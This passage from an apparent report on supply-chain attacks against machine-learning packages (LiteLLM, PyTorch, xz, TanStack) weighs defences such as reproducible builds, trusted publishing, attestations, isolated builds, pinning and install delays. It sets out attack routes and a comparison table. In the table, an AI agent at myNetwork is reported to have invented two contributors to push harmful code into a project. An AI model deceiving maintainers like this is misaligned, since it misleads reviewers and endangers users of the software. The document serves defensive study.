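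SafeDep, a security company, compared LiteLLM 1.107.0 with its public repository on the day of the October attack. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, reports that the commit labelled 1.107.0 gave its version number as 1.108.0. The release's source files matched a later public commit, except for five edited files. One edit added a line that put the malicious files into the installable packages. Neither that line nor the malicious files appear in the public repository.

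The other four edits were harmless, and legitimate LiteLLM releases contain them too. A strict rule that every release must match its label would therefore have rejected legitimate releases, and a user accustomed to small mismatches might have ignored the fifth edit. Xz had the same problem, because its archives normally contained build files that the repository lacked. The check is much more useful once a project's ordinary releases match its source exactly.

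It also works only for files that people can read. Much of PyTorch and vLLM is compiled machine code, which has no matching files in the source.

### Rebuilding the package

Reproducible builds are meant to show whether a package matches its published source. The project publishes its source, its build instructions and the exact version of every tool it used. Someone else repeats the build on their own machine and compares the hash of the result with that of the official package. If the hashes match, the package contains what that source and those tools produce, and nobody added anything on the project's build machine, though the source itself may still be harmful.

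The rebuilder also has to start from the right source. Rebuilding xz from Jia Tan's archive would have reproduced the backdoor, because the archive included the altered build file. A build from the public repository would have come out different.

Some organisations go further and publish their own builds of other projects' software. SLSA (2026) recommends these "rebuilders" because they don't share the original project's machines, so an intruder on those machines can't reach people who download from the rebuilder.

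Machine learning packages are unusually hard to rebuild exactly. A compiler may record the time or the name of a folder, which is enough to change the hash. GPU code has to be compiled for several generations of chips, which takes a lot of time on large machines. Some files come from Nvidia already compiled. A rebuilder can confirm that they match the ones Nvidia supplies, but can't rebuild them without Nvidia's source code.

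Nightly versions add a problem of timing, because the project may publish the next one before anybody has finished checking the last.

PyTorch does not appear to offer reproducible builds of its official packages. Its policy of building releases on fresh machines reduces the risk of tampering, but outsiders have to trust that it follows the policy. A second organisation could start by rebuilding only the stable releases for the most common chips. That would leave out the nightly versions, but far fewer production systems should depend on those.

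### Publishing without a stored password

PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature removes the need for a permanent upload token. The project's owner tells PyPI which repository and automated workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement identifying it. PyPI compares the statement with the owner's settings and, if they match, issues a token that soon expires.

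An upload through PyPI's Trusted Publishing comes from the project's registered pipeline, but that doesn't show that anyone at the project wanted the release. If LiteLLM had used Trusted Publishing in March, the tampered scanner would have found no permanent PyPI token. The attack might still have succeeded, because the scanner shared an environment with the publishing steps.

An attack on Red Hat shows that release security still depends heavily on a project's GitHub accounts. On 1 June 2026, someone used a compromised maintainer account to publish more than 30 harmful npm packages, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*. The intruder ran a counterfeit release workflow from temporary branches without touching Red Hat's protected main branch, and npm accepted the packages.

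Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes an optional setting that many projects leave blank. If a project fills it in, npm accepts releases only from a named GitHub environment, which the project can restrict to approved branches. This would have blocked the attacks, unless the intruder had enough authority to change the restriction.

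The npm version of trusted publishing also had a flaw. It recognised a repository by its name instead of its permanent ID (Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*). If a project's npm settings still listed a repository name that the project had "abandoned" (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*), anyone who claimed that name on GitHub could publish the package. Hugging Face had a similar problem with the names of deleted accounts.

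Bloom Security, which discovered the flaw, found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million combined downloads. GitHub, which owns npm, shipped a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. Publisher settings that nobody has validated now expire after 48 hours, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). The flaw shows that projects need to remove old publisher settings, but it is a poor reason to return to permanent tokens, which thieves have stolen far more often.

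### What a provenance attestation proves

An attestation links a package to the pipeline that produced it. The pipeline puts the package's hash in a statement that names the source repository, then signs the statement with a short-lived key tied to the pipeline's identity. Trail of Bits' *Are we PEP 740 yet?* describes such keys as less exposed to theft. PyPI publishes the statement, and a user's software can check it.

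PyPI accepts two kinds of attestation, according to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. A "PyPI Publish" attestation shows which Trusted Publisher uploaded the file, while a SLSA Provenance attestation describes how the pipeline built it. These attestations replaced PGP signatures, which PyPI no longer supports. A PGP signature tied a file to somebody's key but gave no evidence of where the file came from.

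Attestations help only if somebody notices when one is missing or unexpected. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* gives the example of attackers uploading a release directly to PyPI. If the project normally publishes attestations and the user's lock file (a list of the exact packages to install) records them, the direct upload looks different from the project's usual releases. This would have helped less with LiteLLM in March, because the project had not yet adopted trusted publishing, so its legitimate releases would have looked much the same as a direct upload by an attacker.

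Adoption of PyPI's digital attestations is growing but still limited. When PyPI announced the feature in November 2024, 20 of its 360 most-downloaded packages had attestations, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. PyPI's standard publishing tool for GitHub produces them by default for projects that use trusted publishing. By 2026, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

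A project needs trusted publishing to produce attestations, so that figure is roughly the upper limit on how many projects publish them. *PyPitfall* covered 378,573 packages, which means at most about one in seven publish attestations. The share may well be higher among popular packages, whose maintainers have more reason to publish them.

### The SLSA levels and a shared cache

SLSA's build levels describe how far a user can rely on an attestation, the record of how a package was built. Level 1 requires only that the record exist. At level 2, a hosted service does the build and signs the record, so an outsider can't forge one for a repository they don't control. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated, so that one build can't influence another or reach the service's signing key.

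On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 harmful files across 42 packages from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries. This began the campaign that also reached Mistral's client. Code from an outsider's pull request altered a cache of files that several automated jobs shared. TanStack's release job later used the altered files, and the attackers' code published the packages under the job's identity.

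Each package had a valid attestation that correctly named the repository and the workflow. Some reports described the attestations as level 3, but SLSA says that the build service did not meet that level's isolation rules and that one that did would have prevented this attack. npm's built-in attestations reach only level 2.

SLSA's explanation fits the facts, although SLSA has an interest in defending its own specification. The attackers needed the shared cache, and level 3 forbids builds from altering each other's caches. Projects can reach level 3 on GitHub by using a shared release workflow that their own developers can't edit. SLSA points out that users then have to trust fewer people, but still have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

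Other cases followed within months, including the Red Hat packages, which also carried valid attestations. In August, Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* described a package with valid attestations whose malicious code could republish itself on PyPI as well as npm. Mascellino's (2026) *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reported another case in September. A user who treats a valid attestation as a sign of safety would have accepted all of these packages.

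TanStack could have noticed the attack sooner with an alert for packages published during a failed run. Both of the automated runs that published the harmful packages failed because a test had caught a problem, and SLSA estimates that such an alert would have revealed the attack within minutes. The alert takes little effort to set up, and it checks something that the attestation leaves out.

The newest version of SLSA also covers source code. Its Source Track records whether a commit met the project's review rules and which accounts took part. Users could then refuse a package whose source code had not been reviewed, though stolen accounts like those at LiteLLM could still have produced a normal-looking record.

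### Isolated build machines

Isolation at SLSA's level 3 mostly means giving each job a clean machine and only the credentials it needs. A job that starts on a clean machine can't pick up anything an earlier job left behind, and a test or scan without publishing credentials can't leak them.

Isolation would have protected both PyTorch and LiteLLM, even though they ran outsiders' code. Starting each build on a clean machine would have kept Stawinski and Khan from staying on PyTorch's build machines in 2023, and separate credentials would have kept the tampered scanner from reading LiteLLM's publishing token in March 2026.

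Scarce GPU hardware makes this expensive, so PyTorch still reuses some test machines and reserves fresh ones for releases. That is sensible as long as nothing from a test machine can end up in a release.

After March, LiteLLM put testing and releasing in separate repositories to make it harder for an intruder in one to reach the credentials in the other. The separation did little to stop the October attacker, who had a token that worked in all of the company's repositories.

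### A person who approves the release

A pipeline can pause before publishing until a designated person approves the release. This helps against stolen credentials if the thief can't also give the approval. *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) covers release approvals and stolen credentials under insider threats, which is reasonable because GitHub can't distinguish a maintainer's real session from one that a thief has taken over.

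LiteLLM's office-device rule did not meet that condition only because an owner of the GitHub organisation could remove it. A package registry could enforce the approval itself, so that control of the GitHub organisation would not be enough to publish.

The approver also needs enough information to judge the release. If a request shows only a version number, people may approve it without checking, especially when releases are frequent. If the request had also listed every difference between the package and its public source, an approver could have seen the added line in LiteLLM's October release. Collin might have seen the altered build file in Jia Tan's archive, although he would have had to pick it out from the ordinary generated files.

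Approving every nightly version this way is impractical, so it is safer to treat nightly versions as unreviewed software and keep them off machines that hold valuable keys.

### Pinned versions and file hashes

Users can protect themselves without any change to the project by "pinning" a package, which means recording its exact version and the hash of its file. The installer then rejects any file with a different hash. This ensures that users install the same file they chose earlier, which is very useful if that file was safe.

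In March, pinning protected users of LiteLLM's Docker image and everyone else who had specified an older version. LiteLLM's own CI had not pinned its scanner and, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, did not check the file against a known hash.

A version label without a hash gives weaker protection because the label can be redirected, as happened with Trivy. Since March, LiteLLM has made the labels on its Docker releases permanent. This stops anyone from replacing an old image but can't protect people who use labels such as "latest", which are meant to move.

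A recorded hash would also have blocked torchtriton, because the attacker's file on PyPI differed from PyTorch's. But the people affected were installing nightly builds, which change every day, so they would have needed new hashes for each build. A tool that recorded hashes automatically during those five days could have saved the attacker's hash as the correct one.

Large teams often keep a private mirror, a copy of the registry that contains only versions they have approved. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends one for production systems. A mirror also limits what AI agents can install on their own. Adebayo reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer, and up to about 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells security products and may have unusual customers, but even a fraction of that number would be too many for a person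 to check one at a time.

Pins have to move eventually, and each update brings back the question of whether the new version is safe.

### How long the harmful versions were available

With a cooling-off period, a user's installer ignores each new version until it has been out for a set time. This protects the user if somebody finds and removes a harmful version before the wait ends. The known cases show how a seven-day wait would have turned out.

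| Harmful version | Time available | Avoided by a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | About 42 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | About 2 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | 5 days | Yes |
| xz 5.6.1, March 2024 | 20 days | No |
| xz 5.6.0, February 2024 | 34 days | No |

The October figure comes from Martin. The times reported by Jensen and Wang give a duration of 1 hour and 43 minutes. The Docker images stayed up for nearly an hour longer.

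For torchtriton, the wait would have had to cover dependencies as well as the packages users asked for by name. For xz, the wait would have cut the exposure from 34 days to 27.

A one-day wait before installing new releases would have stopped all three attacks from 2026. PyPI's records suggest that a day is often enough. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24, which leaves about 160 that took longer. These times presumably start when someone reports a package, so they don't cover malware that nobody has noticed.

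The speed could also easily drop, because PyPI has one full-time employee for safety and security, helped by volunteers and outside researchers, and PyPI (2026) counts 700 to 800 new projects a day. A week's wait gives them extra time to cover weekends and holidays. The torchtriton attacker benefited from a holiday period.

### Objections to waiting

The most common objection to waiting a week before installing new releases is that somebody has to install them first. McMahon found the LiteLLM malware in March because he had installed it, and Freund found the xz backdoor on a machine that ran Debian's development version. If everyone had waited a week, both discoveries might have come a week later.

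Supporters of waiting can reply that security companies, rather than ordinary users, find many of the malicious packages. These companies download and scan new packages within minutes, and they can do so on isolated machines with no real passwords. This is a good argument for malware that steals credentials, which scanners recognise fairly well. It is much weaker for xz, which no scanner publicly identified in 34 days.

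People will wait different lengths of time before installing a new release. Some developers will always want the newest version, and a company can install it first on a test machine that holds nothing valuable. Waiting is a little unfair to those who install early without such a machine, but they would face the same risk if nobody waited.

More seriously, a wait also delays security fixes. If attackers with AI agents can exploit a published fix as quickly as Jensen and colleagues fear, seven days is a long time to leave a known flaw unpatched on a gateway that anyone on the internet can reach.

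As with delays before a merge, urgent fixes need an exception to the wait that attackers can't claim just by calling a release urgent. The exception should require a published warning about the flaw from someone other than the uploader, and a person should examine the new version before it skips the wait.

How long to wait before installing a release also depends on the machine. There is little harm in running last week's version of a library on a training cluster with no public connection, but a public gateway may need a critical fix the same day. Trend Micro tells companies that install every new release immediately that "you are automating your own breach". That is fair for routine updates, but too sweeping when the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

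No practical wait would have helped with hidden numerical faults like DeepSpeed's, which lasted about a year and a half.

### The cases against the practices

The table below covers the main cases and nine practices, including two-person review and identity checks. "Source comparison" includes rebuilding the package, and "release approval" means that a separate person must approve publishing. Pinned hashes and the seven-day wait protect only the users who adopt them. The table leaves out the University of Minnesota's patches because kernel maintainers rejected all three harmful ones.

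These judgements are made in hindsight and assume that people followed the practice properly. An attacker who knew about it might have chosen another route.

| Case | Would have stopped it | Would have slowed it | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz, 2024 | Source comparison: the altered build file was only in the archive. | Two-person review: Collin might have asked about the unused test files. Identity checks: they might have deterred a lone attacker. Trusted publishing, attestations and isolated builds: a public pipeline would have built the archive instead of Jia Tan. Release approval: Collin would have had another chance to look. Seven-day wait: 27 days of exposure instead of 34. | Pinned hashes: the distributions chose the new version deliberately. |
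| torchtriton, 2022 | Pinned hashes: the file on PyPI differed from PyTorch's. Seven-day wait: the PyPI copy was too new. | Source comparison and attestations: careful users could have seen that the file did not come from PyTorch. | Two-person review, trusted publishing, isolated builds and release approval: PyTorch did not build or publish the file. Identity checks: the uploader had no role at PyTorch. |
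| PyTorch's build machines, 2023 | Isolated builds: the researchers could not have stayed on a machine to collect other jobs' credentials. | Trusted publishing: fewer lasting credentials to steal. Release approval: an intruder would have needed another person. Source comparison, attestations, pinned hashes and seven-day wait: users could have caught or avoided an altered release. | Two-person review: the typo fix was harmless. Identity checks: fixing a typo required no role. |
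| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Isolated builds: the scanner could not have read the token. Pinned hashes: users would have kept a clean version. Seven-day wait: PyPI quarantined the package within hours. | Trusted publishing: no permanent token to copy. Source comparison and attestations: careful users could have noticed an upload from outside the pipeline. | Two-person review, identity checks and release approval: the attackers used a real token to upload directly to PyPI. |
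| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Pinned hashes: users would have kept a clean version. Seven-day wait: PyPI froze the release within hours. | Two-person review: it forced the attacker to use the owner's token. Trusted publishing: the attacker had to alter the pipeline. Release approval: the owner's token could remove it. Source comparison: careful users could have found the added line. | Attestations: they would have come from the real pipeline. Isolated builds: the pipeline followed altered instructions. Identity checks: the accounts belonged to real engineers. |
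| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | Pinned hashes: users would have kept a clean version. Seven-day wait: removal took about 42 minutes. | Source comparison: careful users could have found the added code. Trusted publishing, attestations, isolated builds and release approval: possibly, depending on how the attackers got publishing rights. | Two-person review and identity checks: the attackers stole the rights of legitimate publishers. |
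| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | None with certainty. | Identity checks: users could have looked for OpenAI's verified account. Seven-day wait: the repository became popular in under 18 hours. | Two-person review, release approval, source comparison, trusted publishing, attestations and isolated builds: the attacker owned the repository and controlled everything in it. Pinned hashes: they would have preserved the malicious file. |
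| AI agent at myNetwork, July 2026 | Two-person review: Demir and the maintainer examined the code and rejected it. | Identity checks: the agent had invented both contributors. Seven-day wait: users would have had more time to hear a warning. | Source comparison, trusted publishing, attestations, isolated builds and release approval: the harmful code would have been in the official source. Pinned hashes: users would have received it at their next update. |
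| ByteDance intern, 2024 (alleged) | None with certainty. | Two-person review: a colleague would have seen each change. | Identity checks: ByteDance knew who the intern was. Source comparison, trusted publishing, attestations, isolated builds, release approval, pinned hashes and seven-day wait: the alleged tampering was inside the company and needed no public release. |
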